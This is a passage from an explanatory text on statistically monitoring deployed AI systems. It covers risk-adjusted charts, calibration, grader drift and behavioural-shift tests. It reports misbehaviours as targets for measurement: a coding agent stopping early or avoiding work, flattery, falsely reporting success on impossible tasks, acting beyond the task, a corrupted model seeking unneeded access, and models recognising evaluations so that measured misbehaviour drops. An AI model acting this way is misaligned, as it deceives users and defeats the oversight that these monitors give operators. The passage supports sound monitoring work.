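| Stability Monitor | First token of the visible answer | Up to $0.10 a round for output | Rounding to 8 bits in one round; a small temperature change in 18 | Changes after the first token; uncertain rate of false alarms |
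| Reseller audit (Miao and colleagues) | Text, and access to the official endpoint | $0.003–0.048 per audit | Nearly all full substitutions among 16 models | Can't separate a new model from new settings; resellers that recognise the prompts |

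## Monitoring live use when the inputs also change

Fixed probes contain only the kinds of task their writers thought of. If the company that reads invoices takes on suppliers who send handwritten ones, and the system reads those badly, it will still get its usual score on a probe set built from last year's printed invoices. Results from live use would show the failures. But live results also change when customers bring different work, so a falling success rate may come from the system, the tasks or both.

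### A decline that comes only from the mix

Suppose the company counts one-page invoices as easy and longer ones as hard.

| | Share of invoices in March | Success in March | Share in September | Success in September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Hard | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All | 100% | 82% | 100% | 70% |

The overall success rate has fallen by 12 points, although the system is exactly as good at each kind of invoice as it was in March.

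To adjust for the mix, the company can apply September's success rates to March's shares. This gives 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50, or 82 per cent, the same as in March. It can also apply March's success rates to September's shares, which gives an expected rate of 70 per cent, the same as September's actual rate. By either method, the change in mix accounts for the whole decline.

If the system had also got worse, with September success rates of 86 per cent on easy invoices and 44 per cent on hard ones, the overall rate would have been 65 per cent. By the same calculation, the change in mix would account for the fall from 82 to 70 per cent, and the system's decline would account for the other 5 points.

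A change in the mix can also hide a decline. If success falls to 85 per cent on easy invoices and 40 on hard ones, but 95 per cent of invoices are now easy, the overall rate comes to 82.75. It has gone up slightly while the system got worse at everything. (Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.)

Comparing actual with expected results usually gives a steadier estimate than reweighting. Suppose only 20 of September's 1,000 invoices are easy. Reweighting to March's shares gives those 20 invoices 80 per cent of the weight, so the adjusted rate has a standard error of 5.4 points, compared with 1.6 points for the gap between actual and expected results.

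The company has to sort the invoices by something it knows before the system starts work, such as page count. If it labeled an invoice hard whenever the system needed several attempts, a system that got worse would cause more easy invoices to be labeled hard, and the adjustment would hide part of the real decline. Two groups may also be too crude, since next year's hard invoices could be harder than this year's. Surgeons have the same problem with patients, and they address it by predicting the risk of each case.

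### The risk-adjusted CUSUM

A surgeon who takes the sickest patients will lose more of them than a colleague who takes the healthiest. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) adapts the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart to allow for such differences in patients' risk. It uses data from 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998, in which 461 patients died within 30 days of surgery.

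Each patient had a Parsonnet score, a rating of risk calculated before the operation from age, diabetes, kidney function and similar facts. From the first two years of data, the researchers estimated the risk of death p as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = −3.68 + 0.077 × Parsonnet score

(The paper gives the slope as 0.77, but only 0.077 reproduces its other figures.) The risk is 2.5 per cent for a patient with a score of 0 and 86 per cent for a patient with a score of 71, the highest in the group.

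The chart tests whether the odds of death have doubled. For a patient with a Parsonnet score of 0, doubling the odds raises the risk of death from 2.5 to 4.8 per cent, which makes death 1.95 times as probable. If the patient dies, the chart adds the logarithm of 1.95, which is 0.67. If the patient survives, it adds −0.024, because the probability of survival falls from 97.5 to 95.2 per cent and the logarithm of that ratio is −0.024. For a patient whose predicted risk of death is p, the score is ln(2/(1 + p)) for a death and −ln(1 + p) for a survival.

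| Parsonnet score | Predicted risk | Risk if the odds double | Score for a death | Score for a survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 4.8% | +0.67 | −0.024 |
| 50 | 54% | 70% | +0.26 | −0.43 |

The death of a low-risk patient adds more than twice as much to the running total as the death of a high-risk one, and it takes about 28 low-risk survivals to cancel one low-risk death. As in Page's chart, the total never goes below zero. With an alarm limit of 4.5, seven low-risk deaths in a row would raise an alarm, as would 18 in a row among patients with a score of 50.

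If the standard of surgery doesn't change, this chart gives one false alarm per 9,600 patients, or about one every nine years at this centre. If the odds of death double, it raises an alarm after an average of 215 patients, or about 11 weeks of operations. A chart that just adds up the differences between actual and predicted deaths needs 485 patients at the same false alarm rate. Woodall and Steiner, in *Debate*, also found in simulations that the risk-adjusted CUSUM performs much better than the variable life-adjusted display, a chart that many hospitals use.

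Steiner and his co-authors then applied the chart to individual surgeons. Only 2.5 per cent of the trainees' patients died, against 6.6 per cent for the whole centre. Ordinary CUSUMs flagged the trainees as unusually good in early 1995 and an experienced surgeon as unusually bad in late 1994. Both alarms disappeared after adjusting for risk, because the trainees had been getting the straightforward cases and the experienced surgeon the difficult ones.

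The same formula works for the invoices, with failure in place of death. A failure on an easy invoice, which has a 10 per cent risk, scores +0.60, and a failure on a hard one scores +0.29. When the mix shifts to half easy and half hard, an unadjusted chart that assumes an 18 per cent risk for every invoice rises by an average of 0.04 per invoice, so it will typically pass 4.5 within about 100 invoices. On the adjusted chart, the average score is negative for both kinds of invoice, and the total stays near zero.

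Two warnings from the surgical paper carry over to AI systems. The first is that some risk factors are matters of judgement, so a surgeon who rates them can make every patient look riskier and always appear to do better than predicted. An AI system that rates the difficulty of its own tasks could produce the same distortion without anyone intending it. The second is that a bad result can go on the wrong person's record. When a trainee's operation went badly wrong, a senior surgeon took over and the case was recorded as the senior surgeon's. Similarly, if people take over an AI agent's failing tasks and the log records the results as theirs, the agent's success rate will look too high.

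### Harold Shipman's patients

Harold Shipman was an English general practitioner (GP) who murdered his patients, mostly older women, with injections of diamorphine. Police arrested him in 1998, and a public inquiry later identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims. Could a chart of his patients' deaths have exposed him earlier?

*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied a close relative of the CUSUM to deaths among Harold Shipman's patients aged 65 and over. The alarm would have sounded in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the source of the data and on which doctors he was compared with, so the choice of baseline made a difference of 12 years. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) put the earlier alarm at the end of 1985, only just before he killed the 65th of the victims the inquiry identified. In practice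 there would have been no alarm, because nobody was collecting death rates for individual GPs.

A chart that detects one murderer is useful only if it doesn't flag too many other doctors. In *Following Shipman*, Aylin, Best and colleagues (2003) tested this using yearly patient deaths from 1993 to 1999 for 1,009 GPs in five health authorities. They widened the charts' limits to allow for differences between patients that the data didn't record. The last column of the table scales the results up to the 27,000 GPs in England and Wales, assuming the five areas were typical.

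| Rise in death rate the chart was set to detect | GPs flagged | Flagged besides Shipman | Equivalent in England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 33 | 32 | about 860 |
| 4 standard deviations | 12 | 11 | about 295 |

The stricter setting flags fewer innocent doctors, but it is slower to respond to a murderer who kills at a moderate rate. The online mathematics magazine Plus reports that Shipman's excess of about 10 deaths a year in the early 1990s put him 1.7 standard deviations above normal, and that nearly 40 in 1998 put him at 6.6. A CUSUM adds up each year's deviation after subtracting half the rise it is designed to detect, so the chart set for 2 standard deviations would have gained about 0.7 a year in the early 1990s. The chart set for 4 would usually have stayed at zero until he killed more often.

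Five of the 11 other doctors worked in West Sussex, and *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) examined their cases. The doctors' patients had died at between 1.45 and 2.39 times the expected rate for their age and sex, so chance was an unlikely explanation. But more than a third of the deaths were in nursing homes, compared with about a tenth nationally. Two experienced GPs read the notes of 153 dead patients and found no evidence of poor care. In 39 cases, neither GP would have been confident enough to sign the death certificate, and the investigators attributed this to sparse records.

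These doctors most likely simply looked after many nursing-home residents. The charts couldn't adjust for this because the patient database didn't record who lived in a home. Billett and colleagues note that a "nursing-home effect" doesn't rule out a problem, since care in some homes may itself be poor. They describe the inquiry as slow and expensive, even though it covered only five doctors for one year each.

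An AI provider that charted each customer's success rate would flag many customers for equally innocent reasons. Some would have unusually hard work, and unless the provider had recorded an indicator of difficulty, it could discover this only through a costly investigation.

England began monitoring hospitals in this way in 2007, when a system at Imperial College London started producing monthly alerts on deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and operations across all acute hospital trusts. The national regulator receives each alert (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018, *National hospital mortality surveillance system*).

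### When outcomes arrive late or not at all

Hospitals also use models that predict which patients will deteriorate, develop an infection or die. Monitoring such a model means comparing its predictions with what happened to the patients, which may not be known for weeks.

With 30-day mortality, the chart is always at least 30 days behind. Staff learn of a death when it happens but can confirm survival only on day 30. If they enter each outcome as soon as they know it, the deaths come in first, and a new chart can raise an alarm about a good model. Staff should instead enter patients in order of admission, after each one's 30 days have passed.

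Some outcomes are never recorded. If a hospital confirms an infection only when a doctor orders a test, it knows the outcomes only for patients whom doctors already suspected of being ill. *Validation is not enough* followed clinical AI systems in routine use and included only those with enough data to analyse, yet the availability of outcomes still varied from task to task. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, lists as an open question how to check a model's predicted risks when outcomes are late or sparse.

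A team that can check only some cases can use the method of Pyeon and colleagues, which directs some checks to cases similar to those where the model has made large errors and the rest to kinds of case that nobody has checked recently. This is faster than random checking at finding faults that affect only some kinds of case. But the checked cases are not typical, so their average error overstates the model's overall error. A team that also wants an overall success rate should set aside some of its checks for a random sample.

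Inputs are available immediately, so a team can test them while it waits for outcomes. If the average age of patients jumps by five years, the hospital can find out the same week. That is a reason to look more closely, but it isn't evidence that the model is predicting badly. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin et al., 2025) therefore argues for separate statistical tests for changes in the data and loss of performance.

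Generated text may have no later outcome to check it against. An AI scribe, which drafts the notes of a doctor's appointment, makes no prediction that later comes true or false. Zhou and colleagues tested their betting method partly on data from a working scribe. The method detects changes in the text and can suggest what has changed, but somebody still has to read the notes to judge whether they have got worse.

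### When a warning prevents the outcome

Doctors act on a model's warnings, and successful treatment makes the warnings look wrong. Suppose a model predicts a 40 per cent risk of a complication for each of 100 patients, and a preventive treatment halves that risk. At first, staff treat 30 of the 100, and 34 patients have the complication. A year later, staff trust the model more and treat 90 of a similar 100, and only 22 patients have it. The model correctly predicted the risk without treatment both times, but its apparent error has grown from 6 percentage points to 18.

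Judging the model only on untreated patients is a limited remedy. There are now just 10 of them, so the standard error of their complication rate has risen from 5.9 percentage points to 15.5. They may also differ from the treated patients, because doctors tend not to treat patients who are visibly doing well.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that monitoring can still be valid if it tracks performance for patients with given characteristics and one of two conditions holds. The first is that treated and untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics had the same underlying risk. The second is that any difference in risk between these groups stays constant over time, so it affects the baseline and later results equally. This condition is easier to accept in a hospital with stable treatment habits, and it fails when doctors are still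 learning how much to trust the model.

The researchers built a CUSUM on this basis and tested it on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using data from the COVID-19 pandemic. They also used simulations to examine how too much trust in a model can delay detection of its deterioration. If staff treat nearly every patient the model flags, there are hardly any untreated flagged patients whose outcomes could show that the model was wrong.

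Less dangerous applications allow a cleaner solution. A company whose model flags invoices as probably fraudulent can send a small random share of the flagged invoices to a human checker who doesn't know they were flagged. The checker's results give an estimate of the model's accuracy that doesn't depend on how other staff respond to its warnings.

### Charting calibration

A model is well calibrated if events it gives a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. Franck and colleagues adapted Steiner's method to chart calibration. The chart needs only the predictions and the outcomes, so a customer can use it on a model they can access only through an endpoint.

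The chart describes miscalibration with two numbers, δ and γ. If a model gives an event the odds o, the true odds are δ × o^γ. When δ and γ are both 1, the predictions are correct. With δ = 2 and γ = 1, the true odds are double the predicted ones, which is the change the surgical chart tests for. With δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the model is overconfident at both ends. Events it predicts at 90 per cent happen only 75 per cent of the time, and events it predicts at 10 per cent happen 25 per cent of the time.

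To detect that kind of overconfidence, the chart again scores each case by the logarithm of a ratio. If an event predicted at 90 per cent fails to happen, that outcome had a probability of 25 per cent if the model is overconfident and 10 per cent according to the model, so the score is ln(0.25/0.10), or +0.92. If the event happens, the score is ln(0.75/0.90), or −0.18.

Many models are badly calibrated from the start, and the team has to correct this before it records a baseline. Franck and colleagues trained a neural network to tell vehicles from animals in photographs and compared its confidence with the correct labels on 10,000 test images. Fitting the calibration formula to the results gave δ = 0.89 and γ = 0.17. At those values, a stated confidence of 99 per cent that an image shows a vehicle means a real probability of about 66 per cent. The monitoring team can use the fitted formula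 to convert the scores into calibrated probabilities and then chart those.

A second chart should track how well the model separates the patients who die from those who survive, because a model can be well calibrated without being useful. At Steiner's centre, a model that gave every heart patient a 6.6 per cent risk would have been perfectly calibrated, but the surgeons could not have used it to identify which patients were in more danger.

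### One team's logs of Claude Code

Language-model agents leave detailed records of live use, since software logs every file they open and every command they run. In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip maker AMD, had Claude analyze such records and published the analysis in a complaint to Anthropic about Claude Code. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, the logs held 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 sessions between January and early April.

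The main measure was how many files the agent read for each file it edited.

| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Research actions per change |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Other measures moved in the same direction. The share of changes in which the agent rewrote a whole file rose from 4.9 to 11.1 per cent. A colleague's script that searched for phrases such as "good stopping point" flagged 173 attempts by the agent to stop early or avoid work in the 17 days after 8 March, and none before. The earlier zero is evidence only if the script was already running then or somebody ran it on the older logs. In the team's own messages, the use of "thanks" fell by 55 per cent, and "simplest" became more than seven times as common.

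Laurenzo also estimated that the agent's hidden reasoning had become about 67 per cent shorter by late February. Claude Code began leaving the reasoning out of the logs in March, so she used the length of a signature attached to each reasoning block. In 7,146 cases where both the reasoning and the signature were available, their lengths had a correlation of 0.97, so the signature was a good proxy for the period in which she could check it.

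Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied within days. He wrote that hiding the reasoning changed only the display. He attributed the shorter reasoning to two product changes, one on 9 February that let the model set the length of its own reasoning and one on 3 March that lowered the default effort setting from high to medium. Users could reverse both. Laurenzo answered that her team had tried various effort settings without fixing the problem. On Hacker News, Cherny also acknowledged that the model sometimes did no reasoning on a turn that needed it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced users' complaints to three changes in its products.

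The logs are strong evidence that the agent behaved differently on this team's work in March than in early February. A fall from 6.6 to 2.0 over so many edits can't be chance, even though the 234,760 calls contain far less information than the same number of independent calls would, because calls within a session resemble each other.

They are weaker evidence about the cause, because the team's work changed too, although Claw Times quotes Laurenzo as calling it a "very consistent, high complexity work environment". Her team sent almost the same number of prompts in March as in February, but requests to the model rose 80-fold, partly because the team had deliberately started running many more sessions at once. Laurenzo estimated that the agent's wasted effort multiplied the requests by 8 to 16, which leaves a five- to tenfold increase from the expansion.

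A shift in the kind of work could lower the reading ratio without any change in the agent. Suppose the agent reads 8 files per edit when it repairs old code and 1 when it writes new code. If 80 per cent of edits are repairs, the ratio is 6.6. It would fall to 2.0 only if repairs shrank to about 14 per cent of edits. A shift that large seems unlikely for a team that describes its work as consistent, but a smaller one could explain part of the fall. Calculating the ratio separately for each type of work would show how much of the fall, if any, comes from such a shift.

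Another weakness is that the "good" period lasts only two weeks, and its last four days fall after the model began choosing its own thinking time. Traffic was also growing so fast that the last few days of the middle period may dominate its average. Daily figures would show whether the decline began in mid-February or in early March.

The logs also don't measure success directly. An agent that reads less before it edits may be careless, or it may already have the relevant code in its context. The rewrites, the attempts to stop early and the users' irritation make carelessness the more plausible explanation here.

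A team could get much better evidence by replaying old work. Version-control systems can restore a project to its state on any past date, so the team could take 30 tasks from January, restore the code as it was then, and run each task several times with today's agent at both the default settings and the old ones. This would test the agent on real tasks while keeping the mix of tasks fixed. If the agent still read 6.6 files per edit, the work must have changed, whereas a drop to 2 would mean that the agent had changed.

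### Complaints as a signal

Laurenzo was one of many people who complained in spring 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-April that developers found Claude worse at following instructions and more likely to take shortcuts. Ten days later, another Fortune article (2026) described users who had cancelled subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

The complaints had a real basis and came quickly. LeadDev quotes a technology executive who dates the first fault to early March and notes that Anthropic's public explanation came about seven weeks later. VibeCodeHQ mentions an independent report of worse quality on 8 March, days after the fault. Users try many kinds of tasks, so some of them are likely to run into a fault that no probe covers.

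However, one correct alarm isn't enough to estimate how often complaints are false. Some users of any popular model are always saying that it has got worse. A team using complaints as data should divide the number of complaints by the amount of use, since twice as many customers will send about twice as many complaints about an unchanged product. If a service normally gets 20 complaints per 100,000 sessions, chance alone gives that number a standard deviation of about 4.5, so 34 would be clearly above normal.

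That calculation assumes that people complain independently, which they no longer do once a problem is publicized. Laurenzo's post drew more than 2,200 reactions within days. Some of those people had surely noticed the same problem, but others may have reinterpreted an ordinary bad afternoon after reading about it. Complaints are therefore much more informative if they arrive before a story spreads. They are also much more informative if they give a date, a version and an example, because the team can rerun the example.

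Totals can also hide a fault that affects few people. If a fault triples the complaints from 2 per cent of users, the total rises by only 4 per cent. Sorting complaints by product version and type of task would make the fault visible. Some users leave without complaining, so it also helps to ask a random sample of users a short question. Unlike complaints, the answers also come from people who are content.

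### What a provider can't see

A provider has records of far more sessions than any customer does, but its engineers may not be free to read them. Cherny asked Laurenzo to send transcripts through Claude Code's bug-report command so that his team could find the specific failures. That suggests Anthropic's engineers couldn't simply open her sessions, even to investigate a detailed public complaint about them.

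Transcripts that users choose to send help engineers find the cause of a problem but are nearly useless for estimating how common it is, because people send in failures. To estimate the rate, a provider can count things such as tool calls per task, retries and changes that the user undid, without reading anyone's text. These counts also shift with the mix of work, and engineers can't read the content that would reveal that mix.

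A risk-adjusted chart needs little of that content. A program could rate the difficulty of each task when it arrives, record whether the task succeeded, and keep only those two values and the date. Engineers could then tell whether a drop in the success rate came from a worse system or harder tasks, without reading any conversations. They would have to keep the rating program unchanged for as long as the baseline is in use, and occasionally check its ratings against tasks that users had agreed to share.

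## Tracking rare and safety-relevant behaviour

A system can become more dangerous to use while still passing the same number of probes. If a customer-service agent goes from helping with one harmful request in 1,000 to helping with two, the change affects 0.1 per cent of its answers, and no accuracy chart will show it. Users may even like flattery that misleads them, a behaviour for which ChatGPT became notorious in 2025.

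Each such behaviour needs its own trials and its own definition of a bad result. Most also have an opposite fault, which should be tracked on a second chart.

| Behaviour | A typical trial | What counts as an event | Opposite fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | A clearly dangerous request | The system helps | Needless refusal |
| Needless refusal | A harmless request that sounds dangerous | The system declines | Harmful compliance |
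| Flattery | A user disputes a correct answer | The system gives way | Contradicting users who are right |
| Deception | A task that nobody could complete | The system reports success | Reporting failure when the work succeeded |
| Acting beyond the task | A job with access to more files than it needs | The system alters something outside the job | Asking permission for every small step |

Without the second chart, a system that refuses everything gets a perfect score for harmful compliance.

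Combining the behaviours into one safety score can hide a change in any of them. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) deliberately made a small model worse by training it on subtly harmful medical advice. In a preliminary run covering seven traits, the overall share of acceptable answers fell by only 2.6 percentage points, which could have been chance. But the share in which the model turned down money, access or influence that its task didn't require fell by about 18 points. When Kaplan repeated the test with new questions for that trait, the share fell by 12 points. The first figure was probably too high because Kaplan had chosen the trait for its large change.

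### How many trials a rare event needs

Suppose an event happens in 1 of every 1,000 trials during the baseline period, and the team wants to know if the rate has doubled. It uses a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level and wants 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the doubling if it is real. If p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one, the number of trials is roughly

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

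With rates of 0.001 and 0.002, this gives (0.0520 + 0.0376)/0.001 = 89.6, which squares to about 8,000 trials. At 100 probes a week, that would take a year and a half.

The formula assumes a bell curve, which fits such small counts poorly. In 8,000 trials the team expects 8 events if nothing has changed, and it must set the alarm at 14 or more events to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5 per cent. If the rate has doubled, the team has a 73 per cent chance of detecting the change. Raising that chance to 80 per cent takes about 9,100 trials, with the alarm set at 15 events.

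Both figures apply only if the old rate is known exactly. If the team also has to estimate that rate from trials, it needs about 18,500 trials from each period. Kaplan finds by a similar calculation that distinguishing a rate of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.9 per cent takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

Replies to reworded versions of one question are not independent. Kaplan asked most questions in six wordings, and the similarity between the answers as much as tripled the variance of a comparison. At worst, a comparison that needed 8,000 trials with independent answers would need 24,000, so it is better to write new questions than to rephrase old ones.

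A rare behaviour can be present in a system and still not appear in a test run. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no events in 3,000 trials is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A run of 3,000 trials with no events therefore rules out rates above about 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, but it does not rule out lower rates. In general, the 95 per cent upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so a team that finds no deception in 300 trials has ruled out only rates above about 1 per cent.

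Grading mistakes also matter more when events are rare. Kaplan's grader, another language model, gave the same label on a second reading 98.5 per cent of the time. That is good enough to measure a 5-point shift, but 15 changed labels per 1,000 could hide a rise from 1 event per 1,000 to 2. If a grader wrongly flags 1 in 500 harmless answers, it flags about 3 answers per 1,000 before that rise and 4 after it, and detecting the rise then takes about 20,500 trials instead of 8,000. However, 8,000 trials produce only about 30 flags, so a person can read them all.

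### Counting the trials between events

A weekly count of a rare event is usually zero, so quality engineers instead chart the number of trials between events. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the average gap is 1,000 trials, but one gap in ten is shorter than about 105. A single short gap is therefore weak evidence that the event has become more common, and engineers have to combine several gaps to detect a change.

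A CUSUM does this well. To detect a doubling in the event rate, it adds ln 2, or 0.693, to a running total for each event and subtracts about 0.001 for each trial without one. The total therefore builds up only when events tend to come less than about 693 trials apart.

| Alarm limit in points | Average trials between false alarms | Average trials to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 69,000 | 5,900 |
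| 4,000 | 207,000 | 8,400 |

A team that runs 1,000 trials a day with the lower limit will get a false alarm about every ten weeks and detect a doubling in about six days. It will detect a large jump much sooner, because five events in quick succession are enough to pass 3,000.

### Harder scenarios

The easiest way to reduce the number of trials is to test in situations where the behaviour is more common. Detecting a doubling of the odds takes about 8,000 trials when the starting rate is 0.1 per cent, 820 when it is 1 per cent, and 100 when it is 10 per cent.

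A safety test that is too easy doesn't give a useful signal of small changes. In its GPT-5 system card, the document that reports a model's safety results at release, OpenAI acknowledges that recent models score almost perfectly on its standard test of forbidden requests.

Longer conversations can make a scenario harder. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, includes 229 real conversations in which the first violation came after the opening turn. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a second model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas for 20 turns.

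Changing a setting can also expose a shift. Kaplan's spoiled model could reason before it answered. When three-quarters of its training examples were harmful and reasoning was on, its answers on self-interest were within 3 points of those from a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, they were 30 points worse. Customers often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so a baseline recorded only with reasoning on would not have been enough to detect a change that some of them would experience.

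Hard scenarios are less realistic than ordinary use, so a rise from 10 to 18 per cent in one of them doesn't mean that the rate in ordinary use has gone from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. A provider may also have trained the model on similar scenarios, which improves its test results but not its behaviour in ordinary use. Results can also depend on how the model is accessed. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much bad behaviour in GPT-4o through the API as through the ChatGPT website, although OpenAI described the API version as a way to test the chat model. A team should use the hard scenarios to raise alarms and also run a large set of ordinary requests, which will detect only big increases but will show whether customers are likely to encounter the behaviour.

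### Behavioural shift auditing

The tests so far look for a change of a chosen size in a yes-or-no result. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a more flexible method. It needs a supply of prompts, access to both the baseline model and the current one, and a function that scores each answer between 0 and 1, for example by how toxic it is. The method works like the bets described earlier, in which a gambler wins money if something has changed. It starts with 1 unit of money and repeats these steps:

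1. Send a new prompt to both models and score the two answers.
2. Feed both scores to a small neural network, φ, whose output always stays between −½ and ½. Training on the earlier results has taught it to give high values to the baseline model's scores and low values to the current model's.
3. Multiply the money by 1 + φ(baseline score) − φ(current score).
4. Raise an alarm if the money has reached 1/α, which is 20 units for a false-alarm limit of 5 per cent.
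5. Retrain the network on all the results so far.

If the network gives 0.15 to the baseline's score and −0.05 to the current model's, the money grows by a factor of 1.2. If the models behave alike, the two values are equal on average, so the bet is fair and, as before, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5 per cent. This holds only if the network bets on the new scores before training on them, because otherwise it could bet on a known result.

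A tolerance, ε, lets the team ignore small shifts. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average difference, φ(baseline score) − φ(current score), that any network of the chosen type could produce. They divide each multiplier by e^ε. If the true distance is no more than ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit from a shift the team has agreed to accept. But the division also slows the detection of larger shifts. With ε = 0.0038, it shrinks the gambler's money by a factor of 45 over 1,000 prompts, and the bets have to make up that loss.

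The researchers first tested the method on toxicity, with the tolerance set to zero. They removed the safety training of three small models, from Meta, Google and Mistral, in stages to make ten altered copies of each. For Meta's Llama 3, the test detected even the copies closest to the original almost 80 per cent of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for more distant copies. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent over 4,000 prompts. An earlier version of the paper, *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024), also reports the results of comparing each of the ten altered copies of Llama 3 with itself. One copy had a false-alarm rate of 8 per cent, or 2 runs in 24, and the other nine had no false alarms.

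The researchers then trained Llama 3 separately on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as sorting text or writing code, and all five resulting models were more toxic than the original. One was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. The strictest tolerance they used was 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and itself with different sampling settings. At low tolerances the test flagged all five models every time, and it flagged each one less often as the tolerance approached that model's true distance. At two settings beyond the true distance, the test still flagged one model in 3 of 24 runs. If the true false-alarm rate were 5 per cent, three or more false alarms would occur about 12 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence against the guarantee.

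The translation experiment used English–Spanish and English–French texts and scored each answer by its overlap with a reference translation. Llama 3 averaged 0.168 with plain prompts and 0.177 with prompts that included examples. The researchers set the tolerance at the distance between those two, about 0.0072, so that only changes larger than the effect of rewording the prompt would count. They then compared Llama 3 with Aya 23, a multilingual model that averaged 0.297, and the test detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts. That difference was very large, and it was an improvement, which the test can't distinguish from a decline because it measures only the size of a change.

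Richter and colleagues say the method needs hundreds of prompts, but that figure applies to changes that affect many scores at once. If the rate of an event rises from 1 to 2 per 1,000, even a gambler who knew the best bet in advance would gain only about 0.017 per cent per prompt, and would need about 17,600 prompts on each model to reach 20 units. The researchers also warn that the test can miss highly isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts never set off, and that nobody yet has a good scoring function for deception.

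### When the grader changes

Switching to a new version of a grader model can change scores even more than in the earlier examples. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared reviews of the same scientific papers by earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini. Acceptance rates fell by 52 percentage points with the later version of Claude Opus and 53 with the later version of Gemini, and no paper moved from rejection to acceptance. Running the same version again changed at most five verdicts.

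As with faulty test tasks, a constant error does less harm than a changing one. Kaplan's grader recognised only 77 per cent of answers known to contain harmful medical advice. If the true rate of such answers rises from 10 to 20 per cent, the measured rate rises from 7.7 to 15.4 per cent, which still shows the doubling but understates the increase in percentage points. But if a new version of the grader recognises 90 per cent, an unchanged system with a true rate of 10 per cent appears to go from 7.7 to 9.0 per cent, a relative increase of 17 per cent.

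The safest grader, like the best reference system, is therefore an open-weight model that the team runs itself. *EUDAIMONIA* used one version of Claude to grade 22 models in May 2026 and four newer ones released in September. Replacing Claude with a grader from OpenAI or Google hardly changed the ranking of the models. This is less reassuring for monitoring than for a league table, because a stricter grader can lower every score without changing the ranking.

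When a team replaces its grader and recalculates the baseline, a small sample of the stored answers isn't enough to measure rare events. If an event occurs in 1 of every 1,000 answers, a sample of 300 will usually contain none. The team should re-score as much of the archive as is practical, including every answer that the old grader flagged.

Before using a new grader, the team should check that it works. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* recommends about 200 gradings of a fixed set of answers. If all the scores have moved by the same amount, the team can correct for the shift. If the ranking of the answers has changed, the team must regrade the old answers. If nearly all the answers now get the same score, the team should not use the new grader. The version of Mistral that failed in this way still wrote a sensible, specific comment on each proposal, so someone reading only the comments would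 not have noticed the failure.

The same check can run continuously. In *Who Drifted*, a program regularly re-scores the human-graded anchor items and identifies the grader as the cause if those scores shift before the main alarm or soon after it. It did so in all 60 runs with a real change of grader version, and in 110 of 120 runs with a stricter grading prompt. These checks must be frequent enough to detect a faulty grader before the main chart does, or the team will look for a fault in a healthy system.

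### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that a prompt is a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like 76 per cent of the time and the strongest 89 per cent. The newest model from each of three large developers did better than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that a simple classifier reading their internal activity could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all of them.

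These results measure whether models can recognise a test, not whether recognising it changes their behaviour. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Judges rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 for resemblance to a test, but the most test-like questions showed no more and no less drift than the others. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), whom Kaplan cites, found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. However, Kaplan mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a model because it seemed to recognise the evaluation.

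The main danger for monitoring is that how often a model recognises tests changes between versions. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of ordinary cases and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the probes, the measured rate is 1 per cent. The next version misbehaves in 5 per cent of ordinary cases but recognises 80 per cent of the probes. The measured rate is still 1 per cent (0.2 × 5), although misbehaviour in ordinary use is two and a half times as common.

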